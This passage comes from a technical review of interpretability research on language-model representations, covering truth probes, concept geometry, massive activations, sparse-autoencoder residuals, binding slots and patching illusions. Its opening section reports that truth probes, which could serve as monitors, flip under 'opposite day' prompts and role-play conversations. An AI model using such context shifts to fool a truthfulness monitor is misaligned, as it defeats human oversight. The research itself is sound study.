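With no other text before the question, the probe separated true and false answers cleanly. After a short exchange in which the user declared it "opposite day", it scored false answers higher than true ones. A probe for ethical answers also flipped. The factuality probe may have detected the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore retrained it with opposite-day prompts included, so that it had to separate truth from expected behaviour.

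The new probe also flipped. In one test, they replayed a conversation in which a chatbot described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin became negative for questions related to the conversation but stayed about the same for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The same happened in a conversation about whether the model was conscious. A science fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt presented it as a story.

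We can't fix this by reversing our reading of the whole axis, because at the same point in the conversation the direction gave the right reading for sound in a vacuum and the wrong one for chakras. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model is playing a role that the conversation calls for. In that case the direction might have a stable meaning, something like "true according to the current role", and we would just be wrong to call it "true". The probe for "my piece" in Othello worked better than the one for "black" for a similar reason. But nobody has shown that this meaning holds across all kinds of text, and a monitor that reads the direction as "true" would fail whether or not it does.

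### Tidy shapes from nonsense categories

Researchers also infer meaning from the arrangement of several concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that in Google's Gemma model, the vectors for kinds of animal, such as "mammal" and "reptile", form the corners of a simplex, the equivalent of an equilateral triangle in any number of dimensions. It also reported that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal". But the same method produces simplices from categories of random, unrelated words.

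This is what we should expect in a space with so many dimensions. The dot product of two random unit vectors $u$ and $v$ in $n$ dimensions averages zero and has a variance of $1/n$. Gemma's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so a typical value is about 0.02. The squared distance between the vectors is then

$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\,u\cdot v \approx 2$$

Any handful of random unit vectors are therefore almost equally far apart, so they form a nearly regular simplex. The method also first rescales the space so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction, which tends to make unrelated vectors even closer to perpendicular.

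The right angle between "animal" and the step to "mammal" can arise in a similar way. Suppose that all word vectors have length $r$ and are perpendicular, and that a category's vector is the average of its words. (The paper's own estimate is more elaborate.) Let the larger category have $N$ words and the vector $p$, and let the smaller one consist of some of those words and have the vector $c$. Then

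$$c\cdot p = \frac{r^2}{N} = p\cdot p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (c-p)\cdot p = 0$$

The angle is exactly 90 degrees whatever the words mean, simply because one list contains the other.

The paper later added a control for this. Shuffling the words but keeping one list inside the other preserved the right angle. Estimating the two categories from separate sets of words removed it for shuffled words but not for real categories. The right angles in real hierarchies therefore seem to reflect meaning. The simplices are much weaker evidence, although in one replication those for random words were smaller than those for animals, so their size may be more informative than their shape.

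### Reading concepts from the signs of coordinates

*Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, 2026) is the most direct challenge to all this. It argues that the standard axes already provide a usable set of features, with the sign of each coordinate encoding content and its size encoding confidence. Its tests cover four language models, two image models and one audio model.

Nalagatla ran every token in a language model's vocabulary through the model by itself and recorded the sign of each coordinate. For each of 175 categories, such as animals or emotions, he chose 50 example words. Let $p_c$ be the share of these words with a positive sign on a coordinate, and $p_0$ the share for the rest of the vocabulary. The coordinate's score is

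$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + |p_c - p_0|}{2}$$

A coordinate's score for a category is the probability that it ranks a random member of the category above a random non-member, with ties counting as half. A useless coordinate scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. To classify a new word, Nalagatla counts how many of the coordinates that score at least 0.75 for the category have the expected sign.

The count had an average AUC between 0.975 and 0.993 in the four language models, while the best single coordinate averaged only 0.77 to 0.84. An AUC of 0.80 could mean, for example, that the sign is positive for 80% of animal words and 20% of other tokens. In a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens with 500 animal words, 400 animal words and about 49,500 other tokens would have a positive sign. Fewer than 1% of the tokens with a positive sign would be animals, so calling this the animal coordinate would be misleading.

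A large group of weak signals can still be reliable. Suppose that 400 coordinates each have the expected sign for 60% of animal words and 50% of other words. If they vary independently, the number of matches averages 240 for animals and 200 for other words, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the two groups hardly overlap. In fact, counting matches is a way of reading a direction. If $\pi_d$ is the expected sign (1 or −1) on each of $m$ coordinates, the share of matches is

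$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2m}\sum_d \pi_d\, \operatorname{sign}(h_d)$$

which is a dot product with the vector $\pi$ after discarding the sizes of the coordinates. This fits the idea that concepts are directions, and the method may not need the standard axes at all. A random rotation would spread a concept's direction over many coordinates, and counting signs might work nearly as well there. Nalagatla did not try this. He did show that untrained models lack these patterns, which proves that training creates them but not that it aligns them with the axes. He also found that the weights of trained probes almost always had the signs that the individual coordinates predicted, but this could happen in rotated coordinates too.

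Experiments that change activations also suggest that meaning lies in groups of coordinates. When Nalagatla flipped the signs of a category's coordinates near the end of the model, the logits of its words usually fell by 5 to 24. Flipping the same number of random coordinates had a much smaller effect. Flipping a single coordinate did nothing, and the effect appeared only when more than roughly 200 to 500 coordinates were flipped.

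A coordinate's role can also change from layer to layer. The sets of coordinates for a category overlapped between layers no more than expected by chance, and Nalagatla says that a coordinate for "animal" at layer 24 may encode something entirely different at layer 8. About 42% of coordinates had a different sign when a word appeared in running text than when it stood alone, though most of these had small values.

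The method provides good evidence that some directions have a broad meaning within a layer. Patterns from isolated words also identified categories in running text, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.86 in three models. The matches also depended on context. "Train" matched the vehicle pattern at 93% of its coordinates when it meant a vehicle, but at 45% in "train the network". Across 77 such cases, the pattern scored a word higher in the matching sense 77% to 80% of the time in the same three models, but only 60% of the time in Qwen3-32B. These results make it unlikely that every apparent concept is an illusion like neuron 221, at least for broad categories of words.

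These tests do not cover binding vectors. A model can recognize "cat" as an animal from the word alone, but a token read by itself has nothing to be paired with. Testing whether signs also reveal binding would require comparing passages that pair the same words differently, such as one where Alice has the cat and Bob has the dog, and another where Alice has the dog and Bob has the cat.

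## Do other regions that look arbitrary have a function?

A binding vector looks arbitrary until we know that the model matches it with another binding vector. Researchers have found other parts of embedding space that are just as hard to interpret: the empty space between token embeddings, a few dimensions with very large values, and the parts of activations that sparse autoencoders can't turn into readable concepts. Each might describe the text, have a function without describing anything, or do neither.

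### The space between token embeddings

In late 2023, Watkins explored the input embeddings of GPT-J, an open model with 4,096 dimensions, in *Mapping the semantic void*. GPT-J has 50,257 tokens, so only 50,257 points in this space ever occur as inputs. About 95% of them lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from their average, the centroid, which is itself 1.718 from the origin. Nearly all of them are also about 2 from the origin, and Watkins first took this as a sign that the tokens lie where two shells intersect. Readers pointed out that in so many dimensions, a bell-shaped cloud of random points looks like a thin shell from anywhere. If $c$ is the centroid and $g$ is a token's offset from it, the two are nearly perpendicular, so

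$$\|c+g\| \approx \sqrt{1.718^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.99$$

The second shell therefore follows from the first and tells us nothing about meaning.

Watkins explored the empty space with the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is", where the ellipsis stands for a vector that matches no token. He did this for 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the centroid.

| Distance from centroid | Typical definitions |
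|---|---|
| 0 | "A person who is not a member of a group" |
| About 1, where the tokens lie | Members of groups, authority, states of being, the ability to do something |
| About 2 to 200 | Many of the above, plus small or round things, holes, animals and materials |
| Beyond about 500 | Members of a group with a common characteristic |

The definitions were most varied at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the shell of real tokens.

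Some of these regions seem to take their meaning from nearby words. In *Mapping the semantic void II*, Watkins moved along the line from the centroid through "broccoli". GPT-J described a vegetable or plant at positions from 0.53 to 145 along this line, but at 0.51 it gave "a person who is a member of the British Royal Family". Between two words, the definition usually changed abruptly near the midpoint. From "radio" to "laundry", it changed from a broadcast station to a place for buying and selling things, and then to a place for washing clothes.

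Such vectors never appear in training, so the model's answers may reflect the prompt more than the location. Watkins's follow-up, *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, provides good evidence for this. It tested 16 models and found many of the same odd definitions. It also tested the prompt with nothing between the quotation marks. GPT-J then described a member of a group with a common trait, and two Pythia models described someone outside the Mormon church, much like the answers models had given for random vectors. Watkins concludes that normalization can't be the main cause, since this prompt contains only ordinary tokens. A simpler reading is that the models are guessing because they have no information about the word.

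The definitions also depend on the prompt's wording. When the prompt began "According to the dictionary", about 90% of the definitions near the centroid became "'to be' or 'to become'". Farther out, all three wordings produced much the same themes, but all three asked for a definition, which limits what this agreement can show.

Normalization may still explain why the definitions become bland far from the centroid. Each layer normalizes the vector it reads, but adds its output to the unnormalized vector. If that vector has a length of 500, an output of ordinary size hardly changes its direction, so later layers can use little of what earlier layers computed.

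Some real tokens produce the same odd definitions. GPT-3 defined " SolidGoldMagikarp" as someone outside the dominant culture. The token was so rare in GPT-J's training data that its vector probably stayed close to its random starting point. This suggests that a point gets its meaning from training, and that having a token there isn't enough.

The best case for meaning between tokens comes from *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025). Marro and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B mixtures of the embeddings for "apples" and "bananas". The model treated every mixture as a fruit, and its answer to whether the fruit was red changed smoothly from yes to no. Near the middle, its answer for the most common colour was green. Marro and colleagues argue that the prompt alone can't explain this, and they are right that the embedding made a difference. But the model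 could produce this answer by averaging its predictions for the two fruits, without having a concept of a green fruit halfway between them. Suppose it gives apples a 60% chance of being red and 35% of being green, and bananas a 60% chance of being yellow and 35% of being green. The average is 30% red, 30% yellow and 35% green, which makes green the most likely answer.

These experiments show that a model can blend the meanings of nearby words, but not that the rest of the space has its own meaning. The rest of the space also has no function at the input, because ordinary text never produces a vector there.

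### Massive activations and attention sinks

Outlier dimensions, the coordinates whose extreme values gave the residual stream its high kurtosis, are a very different case. These extreme values, called massive activations, occur on only a few tokens. Those tokens often become attention sinks, which attract a large share of attention regardless of their relevance.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the two are connected. In Llama 2 7B, the second of 32 layers writes the extreme values into the residual stream. They stay until the second-to-last layer adds values of about the same size and opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

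The part of the layer responsible is the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. If $h$ is the normalized vector it reads, its output at an outlier coordinate $k$ is roughly

$$F_k(h) \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $s$ is a direction that all the outlier coordinates share and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. Doubling the input along $s$ quadruples the output. The formula also explains why these coordinates become extreme together and in fixed proportions, since the ratio of any two outputs is $\lambda_j/\lambda_k$ for every token.

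Almost any token can trigger this if it comes first. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens did so at the start of a text, but rarely elsewhere. The other 113 were mainly rare characters whose embeddings, like that of " SolidGoldMagikarp", had hardly changed in training. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same fixed calculation to it in every text, which moves it towards $s$. Full stops and line breaks can also move towards $s$ because they attend mostly to themselves.

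Normalization then removes most of what distinguishes one such token from another. For example, a vector with 4,096 coordinates might have two that are 1,000 and 500, with the rest about 1 or −1. Its length is about 1,120. RMSNorm divides by this length and multiplies by $\sqrt{4096}=64$, so the two large values become 57 and 29 and the others shrink to about 0.06 in size. Another token with the same two large values ends up as almost the same vector, even if its small coordinates differ. Nearly the same key is therefore available to an attention head in every text.

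Such a key is useful because a head's attention weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place for the unused attention. Sun and colleagues describe the massive activations as implicit parameters, constants that the model stores in the residual stream, and the sinks as a learned way of reducing a head's contribution.

To find out whether models need either, they trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

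| Change to training | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| A learned gate on each channel of attention | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Training only on predictions with long contexts | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

The extra normalization removed most of the extreme values but left the sinks. The gate gave heads another way to reduce their output, and both the sinks and the extreme values nearly disappeared. Training only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context made the sinks much rarer but the extreme values ten times larger. The researchers infer that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby text. None of these changes made prediction worse.

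Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which the performance of trained models collapsed when researchers disturbed the weights behind massive activations. Models that have learned to rely on these constants can't do without them, though a model trained without them from the start can learn another method.

The details of the trigger are still in dispute. The formula above assumes that a gate inside the feed-forward block lets its input through nearly unchanged. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this was approximately true in only one of the six models it examined. In all six, a single coordinate of the block's input controlled the effect. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it was coordinate 894, which had a value of 8.8 at the first token of a random sequence, while every other coordinate was below 2 in size. Massive activations appeared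 when Mao and colleagues gave the block random numbers and moved the largest one to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to either of two other coordinates.

This is the clearest example so far of a single coordinate with the same function in every text. Someone could tell from its value that a token was probably the first in the text or a punctuation mark, but not what the text was about.

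### What sparse autoencoders leave over

Massive activations also make sparse autoencoders look better than they are. These networks are usually scored on how much of the variance in activations they reproduce, and a few enormous values can account for nearly all of it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the variance. When the researchers excluded the direction of greatest variance, the autoencoders failed to reproduce 33% of the variance in the other directions. In the other models they tested, this share was as low as 12%.

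The share of variance that autoencoders miss also depends on the layer. On the prompts in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), it was 6% at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22.

If the remainder were random noise, nobody could predict it from the activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to do so with linear regression on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Let $\hat{x}$ be the autoencoder's version of an activation $x$. They split the error into

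$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r$$

where $B$ is the best-fitting matrix and $r$ is what it can't predict. The predictable part, $Bx$, typically accounted for about half of the error, though this ranged from 15% to 72%. They could predict the size of the error even better, and larger autoencoders mostly struggled with the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues think that $Bx$ contains ordinary features that the dictionary has not yet learned. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this. It found that autoencoders trained only on clinical text left a smaller error than general-purpose ones, and that less of it was linearly predictable. So part of the error is probably ordinary content that a general-purpose dictionary has no room for.

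The other part, $r$, is harder to explain. In middle layers it stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active entries was the same. A new autoencoder trained on $r$ reproduced it poorly and found features that were harder to interpret. But leaving $r$ out made the model's predictions worse in proportion to its size, just as leaving out $Bx$ did.

Some of this may be information that a model spreads over many directions at once. If a vector has equal components along 1,000 perpendicular directions, a code that can use only 50 of them captures 5% of its squared length. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves more generally that the share a fixed number of entries can recover shrinks towards zero as the number of directions grows. The autoencoder would miss such information even if the model used it constantly.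 We can't infer from this limit of the method how much such information real models contain.

### Dictionary entries that are active much of the time

Autoencoders also produce entries that are hard to interpret because they are active so often. A typical entry is active on a few tokens that have something in common, but some are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that the two most frequently active entries in GPT-2 small tracked a token's position in the text. Others responded to the first token or to repetition, though many of their weaker activations had no apparent explanation.

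*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the training method creates these frequent entries. The researchers removed the subspace that the frequent entries span from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no frequent entries, whereas removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of rarer entries did not have this effect. The frequent entries therefore reflect something in the model. Many form pairs that point in opposite directions, because an entry's activation can't be negative and the autoencoder needs two entries to represent both directions along a line.

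The researchers then worked out what some of the entries do. Several in the early layers track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. In the model's final layer, about 20% of the frequent entries raise or lower the scores of next words that begin with a particular letter. Another 40% lie largely in directions that have almost no direct effect on which word comes next.

Some entries in that last group affect how confident the prediction is. Suppose the part of the final vector that determines the next word has a length of 3. If the model adds a component of length 4 in a direction that has no direct effect on the word scores, the total length becomes 5. Normalization then shrinks the useful part to $3/5$ of what it would otherwise have been. Two words whose scores would have differed by 2 now differ by 1.2, so the odds between them fall from $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ to $e^{1.2}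 \approx 3.3$. When the researchers removed one such pair of entries, the predictions became more confident. The effect was much smaller when they held the normalization factor fixed, which is good evidence for this explanation. Other entries in the group had little effect, and their function is unknown.

Some pairs of opposite entries in the middle layers also resemble binding vectors. They stay active over long stretches of text and switch when the topic changes, but the topics differ from text to text. In one text, a pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Strengthening one entry of a pair moved the model's continuation towards the topic that entry had marked in the same text. A language model rated 2% to 5% of the continuations as unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53% to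 80% when given examples from other texts.

These figures come from the 11 pairs that responded most reliably, so they don't show how common the pattern is. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also can't rule out that each pair has one abstract meaning that is hard to put into words. They explained fewer than half of the frequent entries and suspect that some of the others are mixtures of rarer features.

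### Which kind of inconsistency each case shows

A region can lack a consistent meaning because what it refers to changes with the passage, because an interpretation of it holds only for some texts, or because the region does not describe the text at all.

| Region | Known or likely function | Kind of inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Space between token embeddings | None at the input | Interpretation changes with the prompt |
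| Massive activations | A nearly constant key for attention sinks | Does not describe the text's subject |
| Entries for confidence or the next word's first letter | Preparing the output | Does not describe the text |
| Paired entries that follow the topic | Marking the current topic | Probably changes with the passage |
| Entries for position | Tracking place in the text | None |
| Autoencoder error | Affects predictions, otherwise unclear | Mixed |

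Only the space between tokens has neither content nor a function. The entries for position looked arbitrary only because researchers were looking for topics, and they can be said to have a global meaning as much as anything else in the table. The autoencoder error probably combines ordinary features that a larger or more specialized dictionary would find with features that no sparse dictionary can represent, so it doesn't belong in a single category.

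## Does the model use what a region encodes?

We can only say what a region is for if we know what the model does with it. Researchers make three claims about this: that a probe can decode a property from the region, that changing the region changes the output, and, most strongly, that the model relies on the region for that property when nobody intervenes. People often take evidence for one claim as evidence for another, but experiments on binding show that one can be true when another is false.

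### Information that a model has but doesn't use

The gap between what a region encodes and what the model uses is clearest when the model answers incorrectly. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on final-layer activations from trials in which a model had picked the wrong value from several competing variables. The probe recovered the right value in 73.9% of those trials, about 37 times the chance rate.

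A trained probe may extract information in a way that no part of the model could. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) therefore also reads activations with the model's own output matrix, which normally turns them into scores for the next word. In its tests of syntax on a model with 14 billion parameters, the probe was right every time, while the output matrix and the model's answers were both right only 79.2% of the time. The activations contained the information, but not always in a form that the output matrix could read.

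The gap also matters for probes people might want to use as monitors. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke its direction down into entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The entries that mattered most to the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that mattered most to the model's answers. Removing entries from the overlap flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of entries that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random entries flipped 1%.

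The gap between what a region encodes and what the model uses varies by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) could decode a word's category in all four models it tested, but in Qwen3 14B the directions it found had little effect on the model's predictions.

### Two slots in one activation

The accounts of binding vectors mostly treat a token's activation as describing one entity. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested whether it can describe two. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 texts that each introduce eight characters. Four sentences about each character imply one of 15 traits, such as "patient" or "honest". They recorded the activation in layer 45 of 64 at the full stop of every sentence.

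An ordinary probe has one set of weights for each trait. Theirs has several complete sets, called slots, and learns when to use which. At position $t$, slot $k$ turns the activation $h_t$ into a score for each trait:

$$z_{k,t} = W_k^{\top} h_t$$

For each character $e$, a separate matrix $R_e$ determines how much weight each slot gets, and the probe predicts the character's trait from the weighted sum:

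$$\alpha_{e,t} = \operatorname{softmax}(R_e^{\top} h_t), \qquad p_{e,t} = \operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{e,t,k}\, z_{k,t}\Big)$$

All the characters share the same slots, which have no preassigned meanings. At every full stop, the probe has to predict the trait of each character introduced so far.

| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
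| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |

The way predictions are counted explains why these accuracies look low. Each text requires $4 \times (1+2+\dots+8) = 144$ predictions. With one slot, the probe gives the same answer for every character at a given full stop, so it can be reliably right only about the current one. That makes 32 correct predictions out of 144, or 22%, plus some lucky guesses. Getting the previous character right as well adds 28, which brings the total to 42% before lucky guesses. The rise from 29.7% to 47.0% is about what we would expect if one slot reads the current character and the other reads the previous one, both almost perfectly.

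The slot weights confirm this interpretation. In the four-slot version, the probe used one slot for whichever character the text was describing and another for the previous character. The other slots covered the first character in the text, which stayed easy to decode throughout, and more distant characters, which became harder to decode.

The weights of the current-entity and prior-entity slots were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. A direction for "this character is patient" is therefore nearly useless for detecting whether the previous character is patient. Bogdan and Lindsey also compared how similar the traits are to one another within each slot. If one slot were a rotated copy of the other, the two patterns of similarity would match, but their correlation was only 0.34. Noise in the trained weights would lower both correlations, so the slots may be somewhat more alike than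 these figures suggest.

Each slot has a consistent role, but the character it describes changes. At the words about Bob, the prior-entity slot describes Alice, and a few sentences later it describes Bob. The same two slots appeared in conversations where the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. In these conversations, the probe also used a slot for earlier characters described by the current speaker, but it found no slot that always belonged to the user or to the assistant.

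### What the prior-entity slot is for

Next, Bogdan and Lindsey tested what Qwen3-32B does with the second slot. They gave it a list introducing Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David and Elaine, each with a trait, and asked who came after Alice. A second version swaps Alice and Carol, so the answer is David instead of Bob. The researchers copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from the second version into the first. Bob and David hold the same positions in both versions, and only the characters before them differ. The patch moved the model's answer from Bob towards David. Copying the attention keys had more effect than copying the values, as we would expect if attention heads select a token marked "the previous character is Alice".

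The model also uses the slot to detect conflicts between neighbours. Suppose Alice is tall and Bob is cool, and the question is whether any adjacent characters have opposite traits. Let $v^{\text{prior}}(x)$ be the average activation at a trait word when the previous character has trait $x$. At the word "cool", the researchers added

$$\Delta = 0.1\,\big(v^{\text{prior}}(\text{uncool}) - v^{\text{prior}}(\text{tall})\big)$$

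which should make the activation encode an uncool predecessor. The model became more likely to report a conflict, and adding the opposite vector made it less likely to. This worked when they edited the input to the feed-forward blocks but not when they edited the keys and values. The model apparently compares the two traits while it reads about Bob, not when it answers the question.

When the researchers steered the current-entity slot at Alice's trait instead, both the vector and its opposite made "yes" more likely. That looks like general damage, but anyone who had tested only one direction would have mistaken it for a real effect of the vector.

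For simpler questions, the prior-entity slot made almost no difference. The researchers took a list in which nobody is tall and copied in activations from a version in which Alice is. Copying the activations at Alice's own words made the model more likely to say that someone was tall. Copying those at Bob's words had virtually no effect, even though a probe could read Alice's trait from the slot there. The results were the same when the researchers asked for the tall character's name.

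The result for "is anyone tall?" is surprising, because one tall character anywhere in the list should be enough for a "yes". But Alice's words were still available to the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would use the copy at Bob's words if Alice's were unavailable. The model used the same information at the same token for two kinds of question but not for two others, so it makes little sense to ask whether a model uses a region without naming a task.

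### Two facts at one word

If a model can't look up an individual fact in the prior-entity slot, it should have trouble with sentences that attach two facts to one word. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with passages such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model then had to complete a sentence about what one of them prepares or consumes. Because words can't attend to later words, "food" is the first word at which the model can link Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming to their object.

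Most models did poorly on the 400 prompts, although people find the task trivial. Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, were often wrong. Even 75% accuracy would not show success, since a model could reach it by storing one of the two facts at each object and guessing the other. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right most consistently. Both date from late 2025, and within each family the more capable model always did better, so their successors can probably do the task too.

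Two controls suggest that the difficulty comes from storing two facts at one word. When each fact had its own sentence, most models were almost perfect. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the two facts can be stored at the two names.

Nobody knows how the successful models do it. They might combine "Alice" and "prepares" into a single vector and store two such vectors at "food", keep each pair in its own slot, or put one of the facts at the next token. The test measures only the answers, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. It also prevented models from reasoning in writing before they answered. A model allowed to do so could avoid the problem by rewriting the sentence as two simple ones.

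### Binding that an image and its caption don't share

CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, also encodes information that it fails to use. Its image encoder and text encoder each produce a single vector, and CLIP scores a match by how closely the two vectors point the same way. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) had it choose between a correct caption, such as "orange square and blue triangle", and the same caption with the colours swapped. It was right 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on three datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Yet probes could recover which colour went with which shape from either the image vectors or the text vectors alone.

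An idealized case shows how both can be true. Let $c$ be the part of the vector that records which colours and shapes are present, and suppose that it is the same for the image and the text. The image encoder adds $m$ for one pairing and $-m$ for the other, and the text encoder adds $t$ or $-t$. If $m$ and $t$ are both perpendicular to $c$, the image's match with the two captions is

$$(c+m)\cdot(c \pm t) = c\cdot c \pm m\cdot t$$

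Separate probes can learn to read the pairing from $m$ in image embeddings and from $t$ in text embeddings. But if $m$ and $t$ are perpendicular, the last term is zero and both captions match the image equally well, even though both encoders have recorded the pairing.

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) found that CLIP's vector for a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of one vector per object. Such sums accounted for 92% of the variance in the text vectors and 84% in one set of image vectors. When the researchers subtracted the parts for individual colours and shapes from the image vectors, a new probe could still identify the objects 85% of the time, compared with 96% before. When they subtracted the object vectors, its accuracy fell to 1%.

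The object vectors hold the information about pairing, but all these tests only measure what a probe can read. A probe's success may reveal little about the effects of training, since a probe could identify the objects 71% of the time from the vectors of an image encoder with random weights.

Uselis and colleagues think matching fails because CLIP has no general rule for combining a colour with a shape. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from a list of the colours and shapes in a scene, then tested them on combinations left out of training. The predicted vectors usually contained the right colours and shapes, but those for images identified the right objects no more than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to come close to using a separate direction for each combination, the crudest solution to the binding problem. If its two encoders learn thousands of combinations one by one,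 there is little to make their vectors for a new combination match.

This explanation is plausible but indirect, since it depends on how well other networks can imitate CLIP. Models that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch on synthetic scenes give it some support. When there were at least 2,500 possible objects and training covered roughly 30% to 40% of them, these models could match scenes to objects they had never seen. In the models that succeeded, the vectors fitted a formula that multiplies together the vectors for an object's properties, much as Smolensky proposed. Separate encoders can therefore be matched in principle, and the failure is specific to what CLIP learned.

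### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

If a patch changes the output, the region can affect it, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the effect may occur through a pathway the model does not normally use. The paper mainly concerns subspaces found by optimisation. The method it examines, distributed alignment search, adjusts a direction step by step until patching along it produces the desired answer.

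Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. For an input $x$, its three hidden units and its output are

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first also varies with the input, but nothing reads it. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Now run the network on the input 1 and patch in the value from the input 5, but only along the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third unit altogether. The patch is

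$$h + \big(v\cdot h' - v\cdot h\big)\,v = (1,0,1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2} = (3,2,1)$$

and the output is $2\times2+1 = 5$. By the usual standard the patch is a complete success, since the network behaves as if its input had been 5. But it got there by using the variation in a unit that nothing reads to switch on a unit that is normally off.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then says John gave a bottle of milk to someone. The right answer is Mary. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this record to avoid that name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

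The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for the record inside this block and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% would leave no preference on average.

| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
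| Only the part of it that affects the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the relevant later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

At least 2,304 of the block's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on what it adds to the residual stream. The part of the direction that lay in those dimensions can't influence anything by itself, yet removing it eliminated most of the patch's effect. Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

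After replacing the block's weights with random numbers, they also found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is their most persuasive evidence, because a block with random weights can't have learned to carry the signal. They expect to find such directions in any feed-forward block between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several developers of distributed alignment search reject the label. They argue that a layer's activations vary in whatever directions the inputs produce, and that there is no reason for this variation to avoid directions that have no effect on the next step. Even a good direction will usually have a component with no such effect, so the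 effects Makelov and colleagues describe are to be expected.

They use the copying network to show that the test can reject a good direction. Everyone agrees that the third unit, $(0,0,1)$, carries the signal. The part of it that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this vector from the input 5 into the input 1 changes the output only to

$$1 + \underbrace{(4 \times 0.2)}_{0.8} \times \underbrace{(2\times0.4 + 0.2)}_{1} = 1.8$$

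instead of 5, so the good direction loses 80% of its effect.

The calculation is right, but the conclusion holds only if the shortened vector keeps its reduced length. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales it to length one, and say that this would make the problem worse. But with rescaling, the patch changes the output by $\frac{4}{\sqrt5}\times\sqrt5 = 4$, so the good direction keeps its full effect. The misleading direction also keeps its full effect. Because the network has a single output, the useful part of any direction lies along the same line, and a patch along that line always works. The toy network clearly illustrates how a dormant pathway works, but it can't settle whether the test is reliable in larger models.

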